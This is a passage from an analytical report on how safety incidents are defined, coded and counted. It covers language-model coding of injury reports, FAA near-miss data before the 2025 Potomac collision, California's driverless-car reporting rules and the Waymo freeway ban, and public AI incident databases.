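Reviewers still need to read incident reports, because coded forms can leave out important details. The ten potassium chloride deaths led to a remedy because reviewers could see how each mistake had happened. In a case study that the US Food and Drug Administration used to illustrate coding problems, a patient in a wheelchair suffocated in a vest restraint that was too small. The hospital's risk manager worked through the list of codes, entered "amputation" and "hypertension" from the patient's history, and left the device section blank because nothing seemed to be wrong with the vest. Macrae's proposal that medicine use simple categories backed by investigations would use each method for what it does best.

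### Would more labels or confidence scores help?

When coders can assign several labels, they don't have to choose between two that both fit. In a sample of 100 observations from the scaffolding company, the researchers thought that 20 could take either of two labels. One described a piece of metal left on a staircase, which is a problem of both tidiness and access.

When an incident can have several labels, coders have to agree on the whole set. In tests by Ahmadi and colleagues on 100 accidents, the language model GPT-5-mini found at least one correct HFACS code in 88% of cases but the exact set in only 7%. Only 36% of the codes it assigned were correct, so it often got one right by assigning too many. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) reports better results from a larger sample of 300 records about responses to AI incidents, where a model and two people could each assign up to five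 labels per record. The model's set was identical to one person's in 48% of cases and to the other's in 55%. An exact match is a strict test because one missing label counts as a complete failure, but an analyst who counts every label also counts the surplus ones.

In *AISA*, Smetana, Neece and Khazanovich (2026) trained small classifiers on more than 100,000 reports of severe injuries at American workplaces. For the type of event, which has 49 official codes, the classifiers' top prediction was correct in 75% of test cases, and the correct code was among their top three in 95%. For the source of the injury, which has 79 codes, the top prediction was correct in only 69%.

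Smetana and colleagues also scored how firmly the classifiers committed to an answer:

score = 1 − H / log C

Here C is the number of codes and H is the entropy, which is 0 if the classifier puts all its probability on one code and log C if it spreads the probability evenly over all of them. The formula can give a high score even when the classifier doesn't favor a single code. If it splits its probability equally between two of 49 codes, H = log 2 and the score is 1 − log 2 / log 49 = 0.82, slightly above the average for event codes in the test.

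The researchers then tested the classifiers on reports of deaths, a kind of report the classifiers had not seen in training. The average confidence score over the four main fields stayed at 0.81. The score for event codes rose from 0.82 to 0.98, yet in a sample of 100 reports, the classifiers agreed with a human coder only 54% of the time. A separate classifier marked 39 of those deaths as amputations, while the human coder found none. Confidence scores can therefore mislead most when a new kind of event appears, which is when a safety agency most needs a warning. Human coders' confidence might work better, but these studies did not test it.

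### Recoding with language models

Keeping the narratives is a more dependable safeguard because staff can use them to correct other mistakes later. They also make scheduled revisions possible, since staff can recode old reports when a scheme adds or splits a category and so avoid a false jump in the counts. The FAA did this for a single year when it redefined runway incursions. Narratives still lack whatever the reporter left out, and they may identify people who were promised confidentiality, so some systems can keep only an edited version.

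Cost has usually prevented recoding a whole archive. The American injury codes changed in 2023, and Smetana and colleagues used the older version because most of their records predated the change. Language models could make it possible to recode such records cheaply.

Their accuracy so far is mixed. In March 2026, Pulkkinen and colleagues had Microsoft's Copilot label 100 of the scaffolding observations and compared its labels with the workers' own.

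| Researchers' judgement | Observations |
|---|---|
| Copilot and the worker chose the same label | 21 |
| Copilot's label was better | 21 |
| The worker's label was better | 33 |
| Either label would do | 20 |
| Neither label was right | 5 |

If the shared labels were right, Copilot gave an acceptable answer for 62 observations and the workers for 74. Some of the cases counted against Copilot are debatable. In one, a worker reported that an anchor had passed inspection and filed the note under "machinery". Copilot labelled it "Other", which was not on the list it had been given. The researchers preferred the worker's label, but the note did not describe a hazard, and the company later added "Other" to the list.

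On the 100 reports of deaths, average agreement with the human coder also varied, from 30% to 62% across four language models. Most of the models in these studies were small or are now out of date, and newer ones would probably do better. But a better model would not settle whether a slippery yard is a weather problem or a cleaning problem, because the people who wrote the categories never decided.

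*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used three models to sort 6,639 incidents into 20 categories or mark them "out of scope". Having several models vote should remove some random errors, but not the ones they share. The researchers could check precision by hand only for the technical security reports, not for the 342 incidents taken from news summaries.

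If an agency runs the same version of a model over its whole archive, with the same instructions and settings, reports from 2005 and 2025 get much the same treatment. A change in the count is then less likely to come from a change in coding habits than it would be with a changing staff of coders. The agency would still need people to code a new sample by hand every year, because reporters' language changes and new hazards appear. If it switched to a better model partway through and did not recode the earlier years, it would create the kind of break in the data that recoding was meant to prevent.

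## 2013–2026: Helicopter close calls in Washington before the 2025 collision

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), pilots, controllers and radar had recorded close calls between helicopters and airliners there for years.

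The jet was about to land on runway 33, which handles only about 7% of arrivals when traffic lands towards the north. The helicopter was flying south on Route 4, which follows the east bank of the Potomac and crosses under the approach to that runway. The route's charted maximum altitude was 200 feet. A helicopter at that height over the shoreline would pass about 75 feet below a jet on the normal glide path, and the gap was smaller farther out over the river. The Black Hawk was above 200 feet, partly because the Army had not made sure its pilots knew how far off their altimeters could be.

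### The near miss of 2013

In May 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area. Controllers in the airport's tower set up a helicopter working group, which formally proposed moving that part of Route 4 east, over a motorway and away from the approach. Members told the NTSB they raised the idea again in later years. One recalled hearing that the route had to stay for reasons of security or "continuity of government operations", and another knew of no formal reply. Investigators found no record of the proposals or of a response.

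The helicopter chart resulted from a near miss. Controllers had cleared a Boeing 727 and a helicopter to take off at about the same time on crossing paths, and the 727's captain stopped on the grass about 130 feet from the river. The NTSB recommended a chart of helicopter routes, and the first edition appeared in 1986. FAA rules require officials to review such charts every year, but the agency could not show that anyone had reviewed this one.

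The 2013 event was correctly classified and recorded in the FAA's database of near midair collisions, and the people who knew the airspace best had proposed a remedy, but the route stayed where it was. One reason may be that the event looked isolated, because nobody was counting similar events consistently.

### What each system recorded

After the collision, the FAA's data-sharing programme with the airlines, ASIAS, sent investigators its first estimates of close encounters near the airport. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) reports that later estimates conflicted with these, so the NTSB formed a group to review the sources. Excluding the Army's figure of zero, the highest yearly average in this table is about 5,000 times the lowest.

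| Source | Period | Close encounters near the airport | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | Feb 2020 – Oct 2024 | 85 | 18 |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | Jan 2011 – Aug 2023 | 26 | 2 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | Mar 2013 – Mar 2024 | 90 | 8 |
| FAA near midair collision database (all aircraft) | Jan 1987 – Mar 2021 | 30 | 0.9 |
| NASA's confidential reports | 1988 – 2024 | 33 | 0.9 |
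| Army near-miss reports | Oct 2019 – Feb 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| Cockpit "traffic" warnings set off by helicopters | 2021 – 2024 | 5,328 | 1,332 |
| Cockpit instructions to climb or descend, set off by helicopters | 2021 – 2024 | 78 | 20 |
| Radar, within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | Oct 2021 – Dec 2024 | 15,214 | 4,681 |

Finding the pattern in written reports would have meant picking out 90 mandatory reports from 172,518. After the collision, the FAA used an AI model to categorize the reports about helicopters. One theme was aircraft swerving or climbing away during approaches to runway 33.

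The FAA's near midair collision database lists only 30 events near Washington National in 34 years. An event counts if a collision was possible because two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other, or if a pilot reports that there was a danger of collision. The FAA advises pilots to report such events, but no regulation requires them to. If an airline or charter flight is involved, inspectors investigate and grade the risk from A ("critical") to E ("unknown potential"). They rated three of the 30 events critical, 24 potential and one no hazard, and left two unrated. In 2021 the FAA changed its software and stopped adding to the public database, so the public could not see any entries from the years just before the collision.

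A later radar analysis found 348 occasions between January 2018 and February 2025 when a helicopter on Route 4 or the adjoining Route 1 came within 500 feet of an aeroplane using the airport. Some of these may have been safe, but the gap between 348 and 30 suggests that the database missed many close calls.

The Army battalion that regularly flew these routes had no hazard reports about them on file. That absence is even less informative, because the Army did not analyse flight data from its helicopters. A radar study of 13 months of traffic found that 49% of helicopter flights on the northern part of Route 4 went above the altitude limit at least once.

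Cockpit alerts could also have misled a regulator. The collision-avoidance system on airliners first warns of traffic and then, if the danger grows, tells the pilots to climb or descend. Near Washington National it gave 13.9 such instructions per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally. That placed the airport 114th out of 257, so a regulator using this ranking would have looked at other airports first. But the system's designers had blocked these instructions below 900 feet during descent to reduce false alarms, and jets approaching runway 33 were well below that height when they crossed Route 4. The traffic warnings continue below 900 feet, but about half of the airliners using the airport did not record them. ASIAS had identified some risk near two bridges farther from the airport, but none beside it.

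The alerts also drew attention to the wrong operators. Analysts could confidently identify the other aircraft in 123 of the instructions to climb or descend. In 56 of those cases it was a helicopter, nearly always from a police or medical service, although military flights made up 79% of the traffic on the helicopter routes.

### How close is too close?

The figure of 15,214 depends on the distance used as the cutoff. The NTSB gives counts for three distances, all from the same 944,179 commercial operations, which are mostly takeoffs and landings.

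| Sideways distance | Height difference | Encounters | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 nautical mile (about 6,076 feet) | Under 400 feet | 15,214 | 1 in 62 operations |
| Under 600 feet | Under 400 feet | 210 | 1 in 4,500 |
| Under 1,500 feet | Under 200 feet | 85 | 1 in 11,000 |

Flying's *NTSB Urges ‘Immediate Action’ at D.C. Airport Following Fatal Midair* described all 15,000 or so as "near misses". Many probably alarmed nobody, since two aircraft almost a mile apart can qualify. A reader shown only the 85 would have had a very different impression of the same traffic.

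The two narrower definitions also count different encounters as close. A helicopter 1,400 feet to one side of a jet and 150 feet below it counts among the 85 but not the 210. The reverse is true of one 500 feet to the side and 300 feet below, even though it is less than half as far away in a straight line (583 feet against 1,408). Which is more dangerous depends largely on whether the aircraft are converging, which none of the three definitions includes.

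The widest count shows how often helicopters and airliners flew near each other, and the narrower ones show how often they came very close. But the FAA had no standard distance that defined "too close", so it was hard to tell whether 85 was high for such a busy airport. To judge that, an analyst would have needed to count encounters at other airports in the same way.

### 874 flagged encounters

The FAA did have a tool that took convergence into account, the Aviation Risk Identification and Assessment system (ARIA). It scans radar data for aircraft within 8.33 nautical miles of each other and scores the risk based on how close they are, how close they are likely to get and how fast they are closing. If the score crosses a threshold, staff in the FAA's air traffic organization review the encounter.

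Between June 2022 and May 2025, a period that includes the collision, ARIA flagged 874 encounters around the airport. The reviewers classed none of them as a near midair collision, which is hard to reconcile with the close calls that pilots and controllers reported in the same period. The total covers all traffic in the area, so an unknown share did not involve helicopters.

The NTSB found that the reviews were subjective and looked mainly at whether people had followed the rules. A regional safety manager at the FAA said the reviewers' "perception of what is the possibility of collision may be different". A pilot's report of a collision hazard is enough to make an event a near midair collision under the FAA's definition, but the reviewers did not normally search the voluntary reports, where they might have found one.

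Compliance checks were a poor way to find this hazard because a very close pass could be legal. Controllers normally keep aircraft a set distance apart. Under visual separation, a pilot who can see the other aircraft becomes responsible for avoiding it, and the usual minimum no longer applies. Helicopter crews near Washington National often asked for visual separation. A helicopter could then pass a few hundred feet from a jet without anyone breaking a rule, and the controller would usually have had no loss of separation to report. On Route 4, a helicopter could obey the chart's altitude limit and still have only 75 feet of separation.

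Radar data cannot show whether such a pass was safe, because a crew that watches a jet and stays clear of it can leave the same track as a crew that never notices it. A radio recording would show that a pilot claimed to see the traffic, but the pilot might have been looking at a different aircraft. On the night of the collision, the Black Hawk's crew were responsible for visual separation, and the NTSB lists their failure to maintain it among the causes.

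This is a good reason not to call every close pass a near miss, but it does little to justify ignoring them, because even the harmless ones show how often safety depended on someone looking out of a window, sometimes at night. An FAA official later cited this dependence as an example of a risk the agency had missed. Europe's scoring scheme might have exposed it sooner, because its scores do not depend on whether anyone broke a rule.

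### The refused hotspots

By contrast, the tower's working group used the same flagged encounters to identify three places where a midair collision was most likely. In 2022 it proposed marking them as "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. One was where Route 4 met the approach to runway 33, the site of both the 2013 near miss and the 2025 collision.

The FAA's charting office received the proposal in 2023, along with changes to helicopter zone boundaries that were meant to reduce noise. The office made the boundary changes but left out the hotspots. Its manager told the NTSB that "hotspots are associated with ground or surface movement" and were not in the specification for this kind of chart. The FAA's glossary does define a hot spot as a place on the ground at an airport where pilots and drivers need to take extra care to avoid collisions and runway incursions.

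The office was right about the term, but it could have used another one. After the collision, the FAA published special notices for helicopter pilots that highlight "cautionary areas" around the airport.

A warning on the chart might have helped, because many Army pilots thought staying below 200 feet kept them clear of traffic landing on runway 33. One instructor, who had flown Route 4 about 200 times, said the possibility of a conflict had "never even crossed his mind". He had met traffic for that runway fewer than ten times, and controllers had told him to wait each time. He had come to trust the arrangement, much as NASA had come to worry less about the shuttle's foam after earlier landings.

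The warning would not have reached everyone. Two of the four pilots interviewed from PSA, the airline that operated the jet for American, did not know the helicopter routes existed, and PSA pilots' charts did not show them. Moving the route would have widened the 75-foot gap, which a circle on a map would not have done, so the lack of action on the 2013 proposal was the more serious failure.

### Traffic, culture and data sharing

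Classification was only one of several problems. Airline traffic handled by the tower grew from 175,224 operations in 1991 to 294,312 in 2024, and the larger aircraft that replaced smaller ones needed the longest runway. To keep up, controllers sent some arrivals to runway 33 and relied heavily on visual separation. Controllers described a "make it work" attitude. On the night of the collision, one controller was handling both helicopters and airliners. A better definition of a near miss might have helped managers see the risks this workload created, but it would not have reduced the workload.

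The evidence on safety culture is mixed. Some FAA staff told investigators they feared retaliation, and one safety specialist, who waited until retirement to speak, described events that should have led to mandatory reports but did not. Yet the tower's controllers said they were comfortable filing voluntary reports. They filed about 40 a year but got little response from higher management.

Poor data sharing kept others who could have acted from learning of the danger. When a helicopter without a collision-avoidance system triggers an alert in an airliner, the helicopter's crew gets no alert and may never find out. One helicopter operator changed its procedures once it learned of its part in such events. PSA could not see the radar data and had not identified a raised risk of hitting a helicopter. The Army did not take part in ASIAS. But the FAA's air traffic organization had access to most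 of the data, so a lack of access cannot explain why it missed the problem.

The NTSB's finding of probable cause starts with the route's position, the failure to review routes and data or act on recommendations, and the overreliance on visual separation, and it lists poor data sharing and analysis among the contributing factors. That order seems right, because officials rejected or ignored specific proposals from their own controllers, who could see the danger without a new category. The lack of an agreed measure probably mattered because controllers had no figure that managers would have had to explain. Even a good figure might not have been enough, given how long the FAA had known about the misunderstood clearance that led to the crash of Flight 514.

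### The rules sought since the collision

In March 2025 the NTSB urged the FAA to close part of Route 4 whenever aircraft were landing on runway 33 or taking off from its opposite end. The FAA went further and removed that stretch from the chart three days later.

In its final report in January 2026, the NTSB made 50 recommendations. In one of them, A-26-37, it asks the FAA to define a "close proximity encounter" objectively and create a public database of such encounters and their locations. It does not specify the distance. The widest of the three definitions above would add about 390 entries a month from Washington National alone, while the 1,500-foot definition would add about two. If the database stored the measured distances, users could choose a threshold that suited their question. Public access would matter too, since even the NTSB needs approval from the ASIAS board to see some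 of the programme's data.

Other recommendations address the gaps in data sharing. The NTSB wants the FAA to tell everyone involved in a near midair collision or a cockpit alert while the records still exist, and the Army to start monitoring flight data from its helicopters. It also wants the FAA to design helicopter routes with vertical separation from the paths of landing and departing aircraft, regardless of how many close calls have been counted.

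The recommendation that received the most attention in Congress concerns ADS-B. ADS-B Out broadcasts an aircraft's position, and the FAA already requires it in busy airspace. ADS-B In receives other aircraft's broadcasts and can show them to the pilots. In the NTSB's simulation, a system with ADS-B In would have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision and given the helicopter's direction and distance. The actual warning came about 20 seconds before the collision and consisted only of the words "Traffic, traffic".

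The Senate passed the ROTOR Act, which would require ADS-B In, in December 2025. House leaders introduced their own bill, the ALERT Act, in February 2026. The NTSB (2026) objected that it would leave out many of the board's recommendations, including the one on ADS-B In. After the bill was rewritten, the NTSB said in March that the actions in the new text would address its recommendations once completed. The House passed the bill in April. The House version, published by the U.S. Congress, has a section headed "Close proximity encounters" and another on notification, so it appears to address recommendation A-26-37 as well as ADS-B In.

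On 7 December 2026, House and Senate leaders announced a compromise bill called the ROTOR Act. Walsh (2026), in *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*, reports that aircraft required to broadcast their position would also have to carry ADS-B In by the end of 2031. The FAA would have to review helicopter routes nationwide, and an expert panel would examine how the agency manages safety. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026), routine and training military flights would lose their exemption from broadcasting. The Black Hawk in the 2025 collision was not broadcasting, but the NTSB concluded that this did not contribute to the collision, because radar was tracking the helicopter and the jet had no ADS-B In to receive a signal.

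The compromise is not yet law, but both chambers expect to consider it as part of a larger package before the end of the year. As announced, it mainly changes equipment, routes and oversight. Walsh mentions neither a definition of a close encounter nor a public database, so it is unclear whether the compromise keeps the House's section on them. The FAA could adopt both without an act of Congress. Until it adopts a definition, reviewers at two airports can still disagree about whether the same pass between a helicopter and a jet was a near midair collision.

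## 2014–2026: What counts as an incident for a driverless car

People who test driverless cars also have to judge how close they came to a crash. From 2014, California required companies testing automated cars on its roads to file a yearly count of disengagements, called a "disengagement report". Under the 2018 version of the rule, in the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order to Adopt*, a disengagement occurs when automated driving ends because the technology fails or because "the safe operation of the vehicle requires" the test driver to take over immediately. If the car has no driver, it occurs when someone's safety requires switching the technology off.

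Suppose a test car drives 1,000 miles in a week. Its software fails once, and the test driver brakes twice for cyclists the car has not slowed for. The driver also takes control 12 times as a precaution, for instance to pass a badly parked van. One company might decide that safety did not require those 12 takeovers and report three disengagements, or one every 333 miles. Another might include them and report 15, or one every 67 miles, which would make it look five times worse for the same drive.

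The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), which explains why the state dropped the reports, describes the old rule more broadly than the 2018 text does. It describes the rule as covering any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions".

A company could improve its figure without making its cars safer, by testing on quiet roads or by reading the definition narrowly. The figure would also improve if test drivers waited longer before taking over from the unfinished software, which is a bad habit to encourage.

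The reports covered only testing, so companies did not have to report disengagements in commercial service. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives a total of just over 9 million test miles for the year to November 2025. Waymo, which runs a commercial robotaxi service, drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025, 32.3 million of them with passengers.

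### Which crashes companies must report

In June 2021 NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, issued a Standing General Order requiring named manufacturers, suppliers and fleet operators to report certain crashes. The *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) replaced it six weeks later, and the *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) followed. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025.

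The order treats two kinds of technology differently. Driver assistance (Level 2) can steer and control the speed, but the driver must pay attention the whole time. An automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5) does all the driving, at least in some conditions. For either kind, a crash can count if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it, so a company can't avoid reporting a crash because its software switched off just before the impact.

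| Crash | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an air bag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Report within one day | Report within five days |
| A vehicle needs towing | Report within one day | Report within five days, for automated driving only |
| Any other crash with automated driving | Monthly report if it damaged property | Monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated car was the only vehicle or hit something |
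| Any other crash with driver assistance | No report | No report |

Some crashes below $1,000 must still be reported under the exceptions in the third row, although the Automotive Service Association's *Federal government announces less stringent rules for autonomous vehicles* (2025) presents the change as ending such reports. NHTSA's chief counsel said the changes would let companies "spend less time on unnecessary process while still advancing safety", according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025).

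Which crashes NHTSA learns about depends partly on the technology involved. If a collision does $3,000 of damage but hurts nobody and leaves both cars drivable, a robotaxi company has to report it, but a manufacturer whose customer was using driver assistance does not. The manufacturer may not even know about the crash, because it may have to rely on complaints, lawsuits or news reports, whereas a robotaxi company can monitor its own fleet.

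The order does not cover near misses. A crash requires a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. It can count as a crash if a car makes another vehicle crash without touching it. NHTSA can still investigate near misses if it learns of them some other way. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep the narrative of a crash confidential, which may leave outsiders with the codes and little idea of what happened.

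### Counting crashes without miles

The 2025 amendment probably removed some minor crashes from the count, but the total shows no drop. According to the California State Assembly, companies with automated cars reported 927 crashes in the twelve months before June 2026. California, Arizona and Texas have had 2,024 crashes between them since 2021, nearly all of the total. So roughly two-fifths of the crashes in those five years came in the latest year, nearly all of which fell under the narrower rule. The most likely explanation is that companies were driving much more. NHTSA archives data from before the amendment separately, and anyone who combines the two sets will have the same problem as with the FAA's runway incursions.

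Companies with large fleets reasonably object to comparisons of raw counts. The federal order does not require companies to report how far their fleets have driven. California has nearly six times as many reported crashes as Texas, but the difference may only reflect where companies operate.

Safety researchers generally agree that incident counts need a denominator, but dividing by miles alone doesn't make a comparison with human drivers fair. The human drivers would need to be on similar streets at similar hours, and their crashes would have to meet the same threshold, which is hard to ensure because many people never report a dented bumper. Deaths are more reliably reported but too rare to support many conclusions. If human drivers kill about one person per 100 million miles, an equally dangerous fleet would have a 54% chance of driving Waymo's 61.5 million miles without killing anyone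 (e^−0.615 ≈ 0.54).

### From a crash to a recall

A single crash in October 2021 led to the discovery of a software fault in Pony.ai's test cars. One of the cars hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. The DMV withdrew the company's permit soon after learning of the crash, and NHTSA opened an investigation. NHTSA found that the software could treat a tiny rounding error as a mismatch in the car's location and shut itself down. The car hit the sign within 2.5 seconds of the shutdown. Pony.ai corrected the code and recalled three cars. A rule that counted only crashes with the system on at the moment of impact would have excluded this one.

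Sudden stops are harder to identify in crash reports, because the other vehicle usually hits the driverless car. NHTSA began investigating Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, in 2023, after complaints that its cars braked hard unnecessarily and that several drivers had run into them from behind. It closed the case in August 2024, after Cruise recalled the software. Rear-end collisions made up 58% of the automated-car crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022, according to research cited by the California State Assembly, but that figure does not show how many began with an unnecessary stop.

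The 2025 amendment makes this pattern a little harder to find. A company no longer has to tell NHTSA when its robotaxi brakes for nothing and the car behind does $600 of damage to it without hurting anyone, but it still has to report the same damage if the robotaxi reverses into a post.

### Blocked streets

A robotaxi that stops in front of a fire engine may delay a rescue without touching anything, so the event might appear in neither crash reports nor disengagement reports from testing. In January 2023, San Francisco's transportation authority asked state regulators to refuse Waymo permission for commercial service throughout the city. It cited 911 calls about automated cars that had blocked traffic for minutes to hours. It thought the calls represented only a fraction of the stops, since many happened late at night when few people were around to notice. The California State Assembly found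 that the DMV knew of such events only from social media and the news.

That August, Cruise cars blocked emergency crews and froze at junctions, and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV's only formal powers were to suspend or revoke a permit, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. In October a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the person 20 feet. After claims that Cruise had paused its video of the crash before the dragging, the DMV took away the company's driverless permit, which Cruise never got back.

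Complaints from public safety officials about the blocked streets, rather than the companies' reports, led California to pass a law in 2024. The law required companies to run an emergency phone line for police and fire crews, and to keep their cars out of an area when emergency officials told them to. It also let police issue a "notice of noncompliance" to a company whose car appeared to break a traffic rule.

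### What replaced the disengagement report

In April 2026 the California DMV replaced disengagement reports with several narrower ones. Its testing rules also require crash reports in the federal format and a monthly count of miles driven. The crash reports will continue even if NHTSA withdraws its order.

| Report | What triggers it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction stops the system from driving reliably | Cars with nobody at the wheel, and takeovers without a malfunction |
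| Immobilization | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to drive or retrieve it | Stops that the car ends by itself |
| Hard braking | A test car brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and loses at least 3 m/s (about 7 mph) | Commercial service, and roads with limits below 35 mph |
| Notice of noncompliance | A police officer sees an apparent traffic violation | Violations that no officer sees |

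The DMV said it made the change because disengagements "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, welcomed the switch but was less happy about the overall increase in reporting.

Some of the new definitions are better. Companies must report a system failure even if a simulation suggests the car would not have crashed, which removes one excuse for leaving events out. An immobilization report must state whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, interfered with an emergency scene or stopped on railway tracks.

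But the new system-failure report may omit some of the most useful near misses. If a test driver braked for a cyclist whom the car had seen but misjudged, the old rule counted the takeover because safety required it. Under the new rule, a company could argue that nothing had malfunctioned, though the DMV could point out that the definition includes "degraded" performance. The braking report would not include the takeover, since it covers braking by the automated system, not by the test driver.

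The braking reports also contain little explanation. Companies must state what kind of object the car reacted to, with "no recognized object" as one option. The DMV decided that a full account of each event's causes would take too much manual work, though it can ask for one later. In December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights in San Francisco and left Waymo cars stopped around the city. The cars eventually completed their trips. Any that restarted without a human driver would not count as immobilizations under the new definition, however long they had blocked the road.

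### Waymo on the freeway

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In a separate incident on Highway 280, a Waymo car appeared to try to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's DMV barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways.

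Waymo said that the events on Route 101 involved no collisions or injuries (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). The DMV based its case on the harm the events could have caused and how often they occurred. It found an "imminent hazard" from repeated incursions into zones where construction workers were present (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). Waymo cars had also entered such zones in May, which led to restrictions and a recall of nearly 4,000 robotaxis. The November events suggested that the remedy had not worked.

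None of the routine reports was well suited to recording this. The federal order did not apply to the Route 101 events if, as Waymo said, there was no collision. No test driver took over, and the braking reports exclude commercial service. The cars would have counted as immobilized only if they had got stuck and someone had to drive or retrieve them. The best fit is a notice of noncompliance, which police have been able to issue since July 2026, but an officer has to see the violation. An officer was likely to see it on Highway 280, where the car was trying to pass the police, but this was much less certain at a construction site.

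The DMV could act anyway because its new rules let it restrict a permit immediately if it has evidence of an imminent hazard. They also let it open an inquiry based on a credible report from the public or an online post, and a video of the Highway 280 incident had spread widely. Before April, it could only have suspended or revoked the permit, or sought a voluntary deal as it had with Cruise. The ban covered only freeways, so Waymo's service on city streets continued. Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

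The decision seems reasonable, even though the DMV's stated grounds include no comparison with human drivers, who also drive into roadworks by mistake. A car at freeway speed could kill several workers. Waymo's cars also run much the same software, so three of them entering one closure is stronger evidence of a shared fault than three human drivers doing the same.

The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. The DMV can ask the company to list every similar event, including any that nobody filmed. But it has no routine count of cars entering closed lanes, so it would find out whether another company's cars do the same only if it knew to ask.

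## 2018–2026: Databases of AI incidents and their categories

California had no routine count of driverless cars entering closed lanes, but a public archive called the AI Incident Database had already recorded some cases. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists Entry 1547 among those added that summer. The entry covers Waymo cars that reportedly drove into closed freeway construction zones in Arizona and California. The editors put the cars in both states under one number, so an official counting entries would have counted one event.

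People have built several databases of AI incidents because AI has no general reporting system like the one NASA runs for pilots. The databases rely mostly on published news reports.

### Four databases

The AI Incident Database has been public since 2020. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and human editors group reports of the same event into one incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. They do not judge whether the allegations are true, and they normally leave out errors that never got past testing.

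The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also has human curators, but its scope is wider. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes the repository's definition, which covers public events that cause "or potentially" cause harm. In *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) object to an AIAAIC entry about smog from gas turbines at a data centre owned by the AI company xAI, because no AI system produced the smog. The entry is useful for studying how the industry affects its neighbours but misleading in a count of AI system failures.

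The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a much larger collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that since November 2024 the OECD has used language models to pick out incidents and hazards from a news platform. An event is an incident if it has led to harm, such as injury, property damage or a violation of rights, and a hazard if it could plausibly lead to an incident.

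The staff of the MIT AI Incident Tracker run reports from the AI Incident Database through language models, which label each incident by cause, type of risk and severity. They don't collect incidents themselves. In the table below, the tracker's size comes from *How is AI harming us?* by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, and the AIAAIC figure, which is more than two years old, comes from Agarwal and Nene.

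| Database | Source of events | Near misses | Who codes | Latest size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public submissions, mostly news articles | Included if something outside the system prevented the harm | People | Entries numbered up to 1618 (July 2026) |
| AIAAIC | Public sources | Included | People | 1,009 incidents and 411 issues (September 2024) |
| OECD AIM | News articles | Grouped with other hazards | Language models | About 17,048 incidents and hazards (September 2026) |
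| MIT tracker | AI Incident Database | As in the AI Incident Database | Language models | 1,600 incidents |

AIM's size partly reflects double counting. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that articles about one event can become separate entries if they appear more than four days apart. Some entries are general stories about a trend. A search of AIM for American cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025 produced 77 entries. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, three individual cases remained.

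### When is it a near miss?

If a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, the AI Incident Database's editors count the event as a near harm. If the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, they usually do not, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed. The American oil industry does count emergency shutdowns, as a standard example of a Tier 3 event. This gives an earlier warning, since a safeguard that keeps activating suggests a growing problem. But journalists seldom hear about safeguards that worked, so a wider definition might add few entries to the AI Incident Database.

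AIM's hazard category includes both near misses and warnings about possible harm. In an example published by the OECD, the model labeled an article about the possible misuse of AI for espionage and disinformation a "hazard" because nobody had yet been harmed. A robotaxi that stopped just short of hitting a child would presumably get the same label.

It is often unclear from news reports whether an incident was a near miss. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had coders record this for each incident. According to the AI Incident Database, they marked 41 incidents as harm, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear.

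### What news reports leave out

Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps between an incident and its entry in a database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognize that AI played a part, record it, and tell someone who will report it. The database then has to pick up the report and accept it as within scope. If half of the remaining incidents got through each step, fewer than 2% would reach the database (0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016).

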